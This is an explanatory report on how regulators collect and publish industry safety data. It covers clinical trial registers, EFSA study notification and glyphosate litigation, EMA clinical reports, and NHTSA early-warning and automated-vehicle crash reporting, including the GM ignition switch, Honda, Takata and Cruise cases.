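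There is some evidence that sponsors report well when a regulator follows particular studies closely. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires the company to carry out further trials, or the company commits to them. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research from July 2026 which found that companies had completed these trials for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results in the register or elsewhere. These companies had a product on the market and a continuing relationship with the FDA, unlike an academic with an overdue trial from 2019, so the finding is not a direct test of enforcement.

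### Public trackers

Researchers at Oxford set up a website in 2018 to do some of the monitoring that the FDA wasn't doing in public. The tracker, now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists every overdue trial it can identify, ranks sponsors, and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. It was still receiving new data in November 2026.

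A tracker that finds overdue trial results takes little work to build because the law makes the necessary data public. The register lists each trial's completion date, so a program can calculate the deadline and check whether results have been posted. Nobody could build the same tool for TSCA's notices of substantial risk, because outsiders can't tell that a company has found a risk until the company reports it.

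Whether publicly naming sponsors makes them report is less certain. DeVito and colleagues hoped that public audit would help in the absence of fines, but their data show that the share of trials reported on time levelled off a few months after the tracker began. Compliance might have fallen without the tracker, and sponsors may take longer than a year to react.

UAEM used the tracker to pick 39 sponsors with many overdue trials and wrote to them directly. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that the sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. Some improved noticeably, while others stayed the same or got worse.

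The letters may not have caused even this small gain. UAEM reports no comparison group of sponsors that it did not write to. It chose sponsors with large backlogs, and such sponsors will usually clear some of their backlog in any four months. A better test would be to write to a random half of eighty poorly performing sponsors and compare the two halves a year later. The tracker already collects all the data needed, so this test would cost little more than the campaign did.

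### What doctors and researchers gained

The results of many trials are available only in the register, according to two studies that DeVito and colleagues cite. They also cite three studies that compared the register with journal articles, and conclude from these that results in the register are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete. One of the three looked specifically at serious adverse events, which matter most for safety.

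A journal article has limited space, and its authors choose which harms to discuss. They can write that a drug was "generally well tolerated" and mention only the common side effects. In the register, the sponsor has to list all serious adverse events in a table, including those it thinks the drug didn't cause.

Readers can also check the register and the journal article against each other. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020) examined Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval, whose main results had appeared in high-impact journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74 percent of them, at least one result in the register differed from the article. That figure combines trivial differences with important ones and does not show which version was right. Some of the errors may be in the register, whose tables no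 journal reviewer has checked. But before the law, readers of such articles usually had nothing to compare them with.

The compliance studies don't measure whether posting results changes what doctors prescribe or leaves patients better off, so the law's effect on health is largely unknown. The best-known case of a register changing medical practice comes from just before FDAAA 801. After the Paxil settlement, GlaxoSmithKline began posting summaries of its trials on a public website. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague combined trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, many of which they had found there, and reported that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Prescriptions fell steeply, and in 2010 the FDA restricted the drug.

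In 2013 the FDA lifted most of those restrictions, after independent researchers re-examined the patient records of a large Avandia trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The posted summaries had raised a serious concern that the company had not publicised, but they were not detailed enough to settle it.

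## Registering studies in advance and publishing full reports in Europe

Regulators, like the public, can be unaware that a safety study exists. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University compared EPA's pesticide files with those of the European authorities, looking for rat studies of whether a pesticide harms the developing brain. Companies had given EPA 35 of these studies but had not given nine of them to the European authorities. Mie and Rudén concluded that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, how Europe regulated the pesticide.

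The US register of clinical trials makes such gaps easier to spot, because a sponsor must list a trial soon after it begins. TSCA has no equivalent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since March 2021, created a register of studies for pesticides and many food products. The register covers products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses, including food additives, genetically modified crops and foods that Europeans did not widely eat before May 1997 ("novel foods").

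### How advance notification works

When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must tell EFSA the study's title and scope, the name of the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The regulation requires this "without delay", and EFSA treats a notice as late if it arrives after the study has started. A laboratory in the EU must send its own notice naming its client, which gives EFSA a record of the study that the company doesn't control. Laboratories outside the EU have this duty only where an agreement with their country provides for it, so a company could weaken the check by testing in a country without one.

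An application is invalid if it relies on a study that was never notified, or if it leaves out one that was, unless the company has a valid justification. The company can apply again after it notifies or submits the missing study, but no one checks the new application for six months. If EFSA discovers during its scientific assessment that a notified study is missing or incomplete, it suspends its deadline until six months after the company submits all the data. For pesticides, a national authority compares the application with an extract from the database, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023).

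Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical solvent maker, develops a sweetener and commissions a two-year rat study from a laboratory in Lyon. Both companies notify EFSA of the study. The rats develop liver tumours. Larkfield could pay for a second study in the hope of a better result, but it would have to submit both. A six-month delay is a mild penalty for hiding a tumour study, but more importantly, Larkfield can't get the sweetener approved without submitting the study.

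If Larkfield abandoned the sweetener, the public would learn nothing, because EFSA may publish a notification only after it has received the corresponding application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose. Until then, EFSA has the title and dates but no results. A competitor working on a similar sweetener might repeat the experiment. The duty to notify covers only studies meant to support an application, so it might not cover a quick test that Larkfield ran before it planned to apply.

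### Rejections over late notices

Companies and laboratories notified EFSA of over 26,000 studies between March 2021 and November 2024 (EFSA, 2024). More than two thirds concerned pesticides. Novel foods provide the clearest evidence of how EFSA has enforced the duty to notify.

NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023), a guest article from the consultancy Sandwalk Bioventures, examined the first 51 new applications under the regulation. EFSA had evaluated 19 of them and terminated ten, all for breaking the notification rules. Six contained studies the applicant had notified late, and three contained studies it had not notified. The tenth had several faults, including a notified study missing from the application.

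That missing study is the only fault on the list that resembles the problem the law was meant to solve, and the article does not report what the study found. Most of the other faults concerned routine tests. About 71 percent of the tests that led to these terminations dealt with a food's composition or stability, such as whether a powder keeps on the shelf. Applicants had generally notified their animal toxicology and human safety studies correctly and on time. An unfavourable result would have mattered most in those studies, so the rule may have been working even while it penalised companies for paperwork errors.

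EFSA had added to the confusion by not explaining clearly which tests counted as studies. It clarified this in the summer of 2023, according to a follow-up article by Almagro and Gosálbez (2023) of the same consultancy. Companies still have to notify EFSA of stability tests, but not of analyses of a food's composition or checks that a laboratory method works. Yet over 60 percent of the terminations before the clarification had involved late or missing notices for analyses of composition or physical and chemical properties.

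A later study, *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (2025), counted 30 rejections for breaches of the notification rules. Applicants waited an average of 297 days to learn that EFSA had rejected their application, and one waited 570. Including the six-month penalty, a company could lose about sixteen months because it gave late notice of a stability test. Rejections fell from 13 among applications submitted in 2021 to 7 among those submitted in 2023, probably because companies had learned the rules, though there had also been less time for the later applications to be rejected.

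In December 2023 someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about how the Commission and EFSA applied the penalties for late notices. A year later the Ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission and the European Food Safety Authority apply procedural* (2024)). That finding does not necessarily mean the rule itself is sound. Any unjustified breach brings the same six-month delay, whether it involves a shelf-life test notified late or a hidden cancer study.

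This evidence does not show how many bad results the register has brought to light. If the register deters companies from hiding studies, there will be few cases to find. EFSA could provide a better measure by publishing, without names, how many notified studies never appear in an application. The regulation required the European Commission to check by March 2025 whether laboratories were sending in their own notices. The Commission included laboratory visits in its 2024 inspection plans.

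### The glyphosate judgments

EFSA fought in court to keep safety studies confidential shortly before the new law required it to publish such studies. The studies were on glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, relying partly on manufacturers' unpublished studies.

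Two requests for such studies went to court. Anthony Tweedie wanted the two toxicity studies that regulators had used to set a safe daily intake. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, and three colleagues wanted the methods, results and discussion sections of the cancer studies. EFSA gave the politicians raw data and tables of findings but withheld the rest, arguing that releasing it could harm the owners' commercial interests.

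On March 7, 2019, the EU's General Court annulled two refusals by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to release glyphosate studies, in *Tweedie v EFSA* and *Hautala and Others v EFSA*. EU agencies can normally withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless a stronger public interest requires disclosure. But if the information "relates to emissions into the environment", a 2006 regulation treats that public interest as established. EFSA argued that laboratory studies of toxicity did not concern emissions. The court replied that farmers spray glyphosate on their fields, so its release is not hypothetical, and that the public is entitled to information about the effects of emissions as well as their quantity.

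As with section 14(b) of TSCA, the companies' commercial interests could not justify withholding information in this category. But the European rule depends on whether a substance reaches the environment, so it would probably not help someone who wanted Larkfield's study of a sweetener. It also requires someone to request the information, and Tweedie, who began his case in 2014, took more than four years to win it.

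After the rulings, a campaign group commissioned two scientists in Vienna to review 53 company studies of whether glyphosate damages genes. In 2021 they judged only two of the 53 to be reliable by current standards. The group opposed glyphosate, but anyone who doubted the verdict could now check it against the studies. EFSA still found no critical areas of concern in 2023, and the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

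### What food companies may keep secret

Regulation 2019/1381, which the EU adopted three months after the judgments, requires EFSA to publish the studies behind an application without waiting for a request. EFSA must do this once it has accepted the application as valid, before it assesses the product. A European citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate, which more than a million people signed, had also demanded more openness about industry studies.

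A company can ask EFSA to keep four kinds of information confidential:

- how it makes the product, including technical specifications of the process;
- commercial links between the applicant and a producer or importer;
- information that reveals its sourcing, market shares or business strategy;
- the proportions of the product's ingredients.

The first and last items do not cover information that is relevant to assessing safety. For every item, the company has to give a "verifiable justification" that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Separate laws on pesticides, genetically modified organisms and other products can add to the list, but the list itself does not include the methods of a toxicity study or the results for individual animals. EPA withheld such results for Pigment Violet 29, but a European food applicant would struggle to find grounds to withhold them.

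EFSA publishes the company's redacted version first and has ten weeks to decide which redactions are justified, whereas EPA doesn't have to review every confidentiality claim. The company can ask EFSA to reconsider and then go to the Court of Justice. If it expects to lose, it can also withdraw its application before the decision is final, in which case EFSA must not publish the disputed information.

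EFSA also asks the public whether it has missed any relevant data. Up to November 2024, the response was small, except on a few pesticides:

| What EFSA published for comment | Consultations | Comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assessment reports on pesticides | 131 | 1,079 |
| Applications, with their studies | 559 | 48 |
| Studies that companies planned for renewing an approval | 133 | 8 |

The glyphosate assessment report alone received 465 comments, and the one on metam, another pesticide, received 292. EFSA's figures do not show how many people read the other files, and a scientist can use a published study without writing to the agency. Still, one comment for every twelve applications suggests that few people outside the industry examine most of them. The low number of comments on planned studies, only eight, is especially disappointing because critics could still have improved a study's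 design at that stage.

### Clinical reports from the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, began publishing full reports several years before EFSA did. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked it for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, and EMA withheld them to protect the makers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman criticised the refusal in 2010, and EMA then started releasing reports on request.

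In October 2014 EMA's board adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports without waiting for a request. The policy covered applications for new medicines from January 2015, and EMA published the first reports in October 2016. A clinical study report describes a trial at far greater length than a journal article or the tables on ClinicalTrials.gov, often over thousands of pages. EMA publishes it with the protocol and the statistical methods, but without individual patients' records.

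A review of the flu drug Tamiflu had already shown the value of this extra detail. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, completed the review in 2014 using full reports from EMA and the manufacturers. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital. Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu partly because they believed it would reduce hospital admissions.

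Before EMA publishes a report, the company proposes redactions and justifies each one. It also has to make patients hard to identify. EMA reviews the redactions, questions the company about doubtful ones and decides which to accept, and the company can challenge the decision in court. EMA reported that in the first year, which covered 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages, it accepted 24 percent of the redactions companies proposed on commercial grounds. Only about one page in ten thousand contained a commercial redaction. As under TSCA, companies had evidently asked for more secrecy than they could justify, but EMA checked their claims before publication.

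Britain's vote to leave the EU forced EMA to move from London to Amsterdam. The agency lost staff and in 2018 suspended the publication of new reports to protect its core work. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines during the pandemic and resumed more generally in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contain new active substances. The gap in EPA's ChemView database is similar. In both cases, an agency short of staff stopped publishing material that no statute required it to publish.

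The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires companies to submit their full reports to a public database within 30 days of the end of the authorisation procedure. EMA cannot suspend this duty by changing its own policy. But the regulation does not cover trials that finished under the old rules, and the evidence for many medicines still comes partly from these exempt trials.

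### The PTC Therapeutics case

PTC Therapeutics, an American company, sells Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease. In 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked EMA for the report of a clinical trial of the drug. EMA decided to release the report but redact some information, such as batch numbers and details of PTC's discussions with the FDA. PTC sued, arguing that the whole report should be presumed confidential because a competitor could use it as a guide to getting its own product approved.

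An adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, agreed with PTC that such reports deserved a general presumption of confidentiality. The court rejected his advice on January 22, 2020. It held that EU agencies may use general presumptions to refuse certain kinds of request but don't have to, and that EMA was entitled to examine the report passage by passage. PTC had to explain which passages would harm it if published, and how, rather than give a general warning that competitors might misuse the report.

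The case concerned a request for a document, but the reasoning also makes it easier to defend EMA's policy of publishing documents without a request. The judgment places the burden of proof on the company, as the 2016 amendments to TSCA did in the United States. PTC's argument would have been stronger if it had identified particular methods or results that a competitor could not obtain elsewhere, and the judgment leaves other companies free to do so.

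### Rivals abroad, cost and delay

The most serious commercial objection is that competitors in other countries could use the published studies to get their own products approved. EU law gives companies periods of "data exclusivity", during which a competitor can't rely on their studies for approval, but regulators elsewhere may not recognise those periods. Keller and Heckman's *EU Transparency Regulation*, a law firm's article, cites the US Department of Agriculture's warning that early publication worries American companies that register products in the EU. US pesticide law restricts the release of companies' data to foreign competitors for the same reason.

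Both European agencies try to deal with this by restricting how people use the documents. Regulation 2019/1381 leaves intellectual property rights and data exclusivity in place, and EFSA must get readers to formally agree to respect them. EMA's terms forbid anyone to use its published reports to support an application for a medicine anywhere in the world. These conditions would deter a large company with a reputation and European assets to lose, but they offer less protection against a small manufacturer in a country where European companies find it hard to sue. Under the regulation, the EU is not responsible for what third parties do with the data.

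Publishing later would reduce the risk. A committee of the European Parliament suggested that EFSA release the studies only after forming a preliminary opinion, according to Managing IP's *Germany*, but the legislators did not accept this. The delay would have given outside scientists less chance to point out a missing study or a flawed analysis before EFSA formed a view.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, wants regulators to publish detailed summaries rather than full reports. It argued for this in chemicals law, where it also objected to the burden of notifying studies. Former EPA staff found some support for Cefic's position when they checked summaries of Pigment Violet 29's safety studies, which matched the full reports they could examine. But they could make this comparison only because EPA had released those reports.

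The food industry now complains mainly about cost and delay. In 2025 a group of food and farming organisations wrote that the regulation's procedures had "significantly increased administrative burden" (Ingredients Network's *Agri-food stakeholders call for EFSA overhaul*). FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025) reports their argument that slow assessments put Europe at a competitive disadvantage. The novel food rejections support part of this complaint, but applicants had generally managed to give advance notice of toxicology studies, so the rejections don't justify abandoning that requirement. EFSA could shorten the delay considerably by checking the notices within a few weeks of receiving an application.

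EFSA accepts that it needs to work faster. Its director, Nikolaus Kriz, has also called for clearer guidance for applicants and acknowledged difficulties with confidentiality under the regulation, according to Food Safety Magazine. The Commission had to evaluate the agency's performance by March 28, 2026, including whether it needs a separate appeal board for confidentiality decisions. That spring, EFSA's *18th Stakeholder Bureau Report* (2026) warned that the evaluation might be published late. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify food safety law, lists ten regulations to amend, but not the one that contains the duty to notify studies.

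## Reporting vehicle defects and crashes

Some faults appear only after thousands of people have used a product for years. US vehicle safety law therefore relies heavily on incident data, which record what happened in use, as well as on tests. In the example of Larkfield, the invented solvent maker, the rat study is a safety study, while a count of the mechanics who complained to the company of liver trouble would be incident data.

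Incident data can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, but they are harder to interpret than experimental results. Larkfield's toxicologists can compare rats that breathed the vapour with rats that did not. A list of crashes has no comparison group, many of its entries are unproven allegations, and a car model may top the list only because it sold well.

A US vehicle manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA, the road safety agency, and the vehicles' owners. The manufacturer then normally repairs the vehicles for free, a process called a recall. Before 2000, manufacturers had to tell NHTSA fairly little until they reached that decision.

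The weakness of this system became obvious when the treads of Firestone tyres began to separate, mostly on Ford Explorers. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) explains that manufacturers' limited reports had not given the agency enough information to identify the defect, and that many people died before it opened an investigation. The agency had also not followed up after a researcher at the insurer State Farm told it about 21 tread failures in 1998. Congress responded in November 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which required NHTSA to collect early-warning data from manufacturers.

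### What manufacturers report

The reports began in 2003. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, the full duty now covers companies that make at least 5,000 cars or other light vehicles a year, with separate thresholds for buses, tyres and other products. The threshold for most vehicles was originally 500 a year. Child-seat makers of any size have to report.

A large carmaker sends NHTSA four kinds of information each quarter:

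- how many vehicles of each model it has produced;
- details of each claim or notice it has received about a death or injury, including the part of the vehicle that allegedly contributed;
- counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, sorted by component;
- copies of field reports, except those from dealers.

A field report describes a fault in a vehicle in use and is written by, for example, a company engineer or a fleet manager. Small vehicle makers and most parts suppliers don't send quarterly reports, but they have to report claims and notices about deaths. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about recalls abroad within five days. Ford had replaced Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling the agency.

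Early warning data can be five months old by the time NHTSA receives it. The deadline for counts from the first quarter of 2026 was June 3, so a complaint that a carmaker received on January 2 might not have reached NHTSA until then. The counts also contain little detail. NHTSA can see from them that 400 owners complained about the brakes on one model, but it has to ask the company what went wrong.

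From 2004 to 2006, about 60 makers of light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million consumer complaints.

### Which data are public

NHTSA's reporting rule left open whether the public could see the information companies reported. In July 2003 the agency answered that question with class determinations, which decide in advance that a whole category of information is confidential, so a company doesn't have to claim or justify confidentiality each time it reports. NHTSA based these determinations on FOIA's Exemption 4, under the competitive harm test that courts then used.

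Manufacturers had mostly argued that the TREAD Act made all early-warning data secret. According to the Federal Register (2003), they also warned that raw data would confuse the public and be unfair to companies that sought out customer complaints. The unfairness objection is serious, because a carmaker with a good complaints line will record more complaints than one that ignores its customers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted most of the data released.

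Public Citizen sued in 2004. On March 31, 2006, a federal judge in Washington held that NHTSA could decide confidentiality by category, but that it had not given the public adequate notice of these decisions or a fair chance to comment. The agency's proposal had asked about new categories of information it would presume harmless to disclose, but the final rule created categories that were secret.

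NHTSA then took comments and adopted almost the same categories in October 2007:

| Early-warning data | Status under the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Open to release unless the company wins an individual confidentiality claim; the last six characters of the vehicle identification number stay secret |
| Property damage claims | Open to release unless the company wins an individual claim |
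| Production of light vehicles | Open to release unless the company wins an individual claim |
| Other production figures | Confidential |
| Consumer complaints to the company | Confidential |
| Warranty claims | Confidential |
| Field reports, both counts and copies | Confidential |
| Lists of tyres that share the same internal construction | Confidential |

NHTSA withheld the end of the identification number to protect privacy, because its staff had found that they could use a full number to get the owner's name and address. The agency keeps complaints that drivers send it directly in a separate collection, which it publishes on its website.

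The Rubber Manufacturers Association, the tyre makers' trade group, had joined the lawsuit to argue that the TREAD Act itself exempted all early-warning data from public records requests. The Act bars NHTSA from disclosing the data "pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless the Secretary of Transportation decides that disclosure would help carry out the recall provisions. Section 30167(b) contains an older duty to publish information about defects without waiting for a request, and that duty is expressly in addition to FOIA.

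The D.C. Circuit rejected the tyre makers' argument on July 22, 2008, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association*. Judge Garland held that a limit on disclosure under section 30167(b) does not limit disclosure under FOIA. The tyre makers had objected that this reading made the limit pointless, because section 30167(b) already contained the same condition. Garland replied that their own reading made the words "pursuant to section 30167(b)" pointless. He also suggested that the TREAD Act's limit may have filled a gap in the older section, which tells the Secretary when to publish but doesn't clearly forbid her to publish in other cases.

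The tyre makers lost, but NHTSA had withheld even the death and injury data from the public while their lawsuit was pending, as its *Notice of Date for Submission of Requests for Confidential Treatment* (2008) explains. The agency then gave companies until August 27, 2008 to file individual confidentiality claims for data they had already submitted. Public Citizen's *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data* (2008) described the ruling as a vindication, which it was for the data on deaths, injuries and property damage. The complaints, warranty claims and field reports stayed secret under the 2007 rule.

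### One decision for a whole category

NHTSA argued for class determinations mainly to avoid the work of reviewing each confidentiality claim separately. About 500 manufacturers reported every quarter. If nearly all of them made a claim each time, the agency would receive about 2,000 claims a year on top of its usual 450. Most would repeat what the same company had written three months earlier. Different officials might also reach different decisions on identical data. And because NHTSA withholds information while it considers a claim, a backlog would have delayed the release of data that turned out not to be confidential.

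This is a good argument for deciding by category, but not for secrecy, because a class determination that warranty claims are public would have saved just as much work. NHTSA justified secrecy on the grounds of competitive harm. It reasoned that warranty and complaint figures show how well a part lasts on the road, which a rival would otherwise have to spend a lot of money to find out.

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, asked NHTSA to withdraw the class determinations, arguing that carmakers already learn about their rivals' products by taking them apart. NHTSA refused in the Federal Register's *Confidential Business Information* (2008). It answered that dismantling a car reveals the weight of its parts and how they fit together, but not how often they fail, which seems right. NHTSA also said that it did not need to weigh the public's interest in safety,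 because Congress had already done so when it wrote Exemption 4, and that release would bring little or no safety benefit anyway.

A class determination is less accurate than individual review because it treats every item in a category alike. Last quarter's warranty claims on a new engine could help a competitor, but claims on a car discontinued fifteen years ago probably could not. NHTSA's rules protect some other information, such as plans for a future model, only until the product goes on sale. A similar time limit for warranty and complaint data would have kept nearly all of the savings from avoiding individual review and released the data once they had lost most of their commercial value.

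NHTSA still reviews confidentiality claims for death and injury reports individually. In 2007 it warned companies that they would probably struggle to show that releasing these data would cause competitive harm, since many of the cases were already in court files and newspapers. The Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision has since removed the need to show such harm. Even so, a company can hardly say it keeps a lawsuit private, and NHTSA has told companies in advance that it is free to release these reports unless it grants a confidentiality claim.

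### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars because a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position. This shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. The recalls covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

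NHTSA had held relevant data for more than a decade. A 2015 audit of the agency's defects office by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, found that GM sent about 2,000 death and injury reports on the recalled models between 2003 and 2013, about 90 of which involved at least one death. GM also sent about 15,600 field reports. In one from March 2005, a GM employee wrote that a car stalled on a highway after a knee hit the key holder. GM filed that report under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and a similar one two years later under "Electrical".

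A Wisconsin state trooper came closest to identifying the defect. In February 2007 he examined a fatal crash of a Chevrolet Cobalt and wrote that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the accessory position, which kept the airbags from deploying. He had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts that switched off while moving, and three of the complaints mentioned a knee or leg touching the key. GM sent his report to NHTSA that June. Two agency staff members reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the airbags.

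The trooper's success is good evidence for publishing incident data. He was outside the agency, and public complaints helped him identify the probable cause seven years before the recall. But he also had a wrecked car to examine, and he needed the drivers' own descriptions, because a table showing five complaints under "Electrical" would have been of little use to him.

The early-warning data did help NHTSA identify the right cars. In September 2007 an agency screener used the data to support a proposal to investigate airbags that failed to deploy in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The screener linked these failures to four deaths and 29 crashes. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the airbags worked. An investigator had also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars.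 The panel asked for the problem to be monitored, but the screener responsible for monitoring it left in 2008 and nobody took over. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths.

The auditors found the same lack of care in the agency's statistics. NHTSA ran several tests to find unusual numbers in the early-warning counts, but had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. If one model has twelve airbag complaints in a quarter and similar models have eight, an analyst can't tell whether the extra four suggest a defect without knowing how much such counts vary by chance. The staff who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics.

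Some warnings never reached an analyst. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. The agency received thirteen field reports about Cobalt airbags that may have been related to the ignition switch, but staff had read only one before the recall. A single employee, who also had other work, first screened about 330 consumer complaints a day and set aside about nine in ten. As with the chemical notices that sat in EPA's files, companies had sent warnings to an agency poorly equipped to use them.

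The audit made 17 recommendations. A follow-up by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its defects staff in response to an earlier audit but had not carried it out.

### Honda and Takata

NHTSA's analysis also depended on companies reporting everything, but the agency hardly checked whether they did. It had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check early-warning data. The head of the defects office told the auditors it relied on the "honor system". Staff said some companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. In 2004 the office discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required reports, but it took no action until 2014.

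The largest known failure was Honda's. Between July 2003 and June 2014, the company failed to report 1,729 claims and notices about deaths and injuries. It reported only 1,114, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA saw about 39 percent of the total. Honda, quoted in Automotive Fleet, blamed mistakes in data entry and computer coding. In NHTSA's December 2014 *Consent Order*, Honda also admitted that it had wrongly excluded some documents from third parties and had failed to report several kinds of warranty claim since the system began.

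Honda paid $35 million for each of the two sets of violations, which the Department of Transportation said was the most the law then allowed. Ferrari had paid $3.5 million for failures that included three unreported deaths. NHTSA was therefore much more willing to impose penalties than the FDA has been over missing trial results. But penalties deter much less if companies don't expect anyone to check. Judging by the audit's account of an unnamed manufacturer, NHTSA's staff asked Honda about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, yet the agency took no enforcement action until Honda reported the omissions itself.

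The settlement went further than the early-warning rules by requiring Honda to pay for two outside audits of its reporting, make them public, and give up the right to claim that any part of them was confidential.

Honda's reporting was scrutinized again in 2014, during NHTSA's investigation of Takata, a Japanese company that supplied airbags to Honda and many other carmakers. Heat and humidity could degrade the propellant in Takata's inflators, causing them to explode in a crash and spray metal into the car. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States. NHTSA had examined one of Honda's early recalls of these airbags in 2009 and closed that inquiry in 2010. It opened a new investigation in June 2014.

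Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said that Takata's airbags were among the defects Honda had failed to report (Corporate Crime Reporter's *Honda Fined $70 Million*). The consent order gave Honda 30 days to identify any unreported incident in which an inflator had ruptured. The order doesn't establish that complete reports would have led NHTSA to the defect sooner, and the agency's handling of the Cobalt is a reason to doubt that they would have.

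The best early evidence about the inflators was in Takata's own tests. The company pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test results over many years. As a parts supplier, it had to send NHTSA early-warning reports only about deaths, so the system did not cover its tests. Incident data could reveal the danger only after inflators had begun to rupture in people's cars. A duty to submit the original test records might have exposed the problem earlier, if Takata had not falsified those too.

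### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing general order that set up a separate reporting system for cars that partly or fully drive themselves. The order uses the agency's existing power to demand information from companies. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It applies to driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a person supervises, and to automated driving systems such as those in Waymo's driverless taxis.

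Under the original order, a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it. A crash counted as serious if someone died or needed hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle had to be towed. Companies with automated driving systems also had to report minor crashes every month.

NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, including the company, the model, the month, the city and the worst injury. Companies could claim confidentiality for only three of the main fields: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA decided in advance what companies could not keep secret, which is close to the reverse of a class determination.

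These three fields are the ones an outsider most needs to work out why a car crashed. Waymo has let NHTSA publish its descriptions, while Tesla had the agency black out its own, including those for crashes of its robotaxis in Texas in 2025. The public could learn that a Tesla had hit a fixed object and that nobody was hurt, but not what the system had been doing. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing fields, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to assess its technology.

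NHTSA relaxed the order, effective June 2025. Companies now had five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. The longer deadline makes little difference to the public, because NHTSA releases the data in batches. Dropping the towing criterion matters more, because it removes crashes that were violent enough to disable a car but hurt nobody, and makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones.

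The totals were already easy to misread. When NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. That doesn't show that its system was more dangerous, because companies did not have to report the miles their systems had driven. Tesla also had many more such cars on the road than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data back automatically, while some other companies learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can use the crash reports to calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

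Even Tesla's data had large gaps. In 2024 NHTSA reported that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. The car also needed a mobile signal and a working antenna after the impact to send Tesla the data. The order requires companies to report only the crashes they know about, so a company can comply fully and still leave many crashes unreported.

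The order has nevertheless given NHTSA some early warnings. In October 2024 the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian. The agency received a separate report describing each crash, whereas four cases would not have stood out among millions of warranty claims.

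NHTSA still depends on companies to report promptly and accurately. In August 2025 it began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. A more serious case involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by GM. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and paid a separate $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Someone who read only the public database could not have noticed the omission, because Cruise had supplied the account in it.

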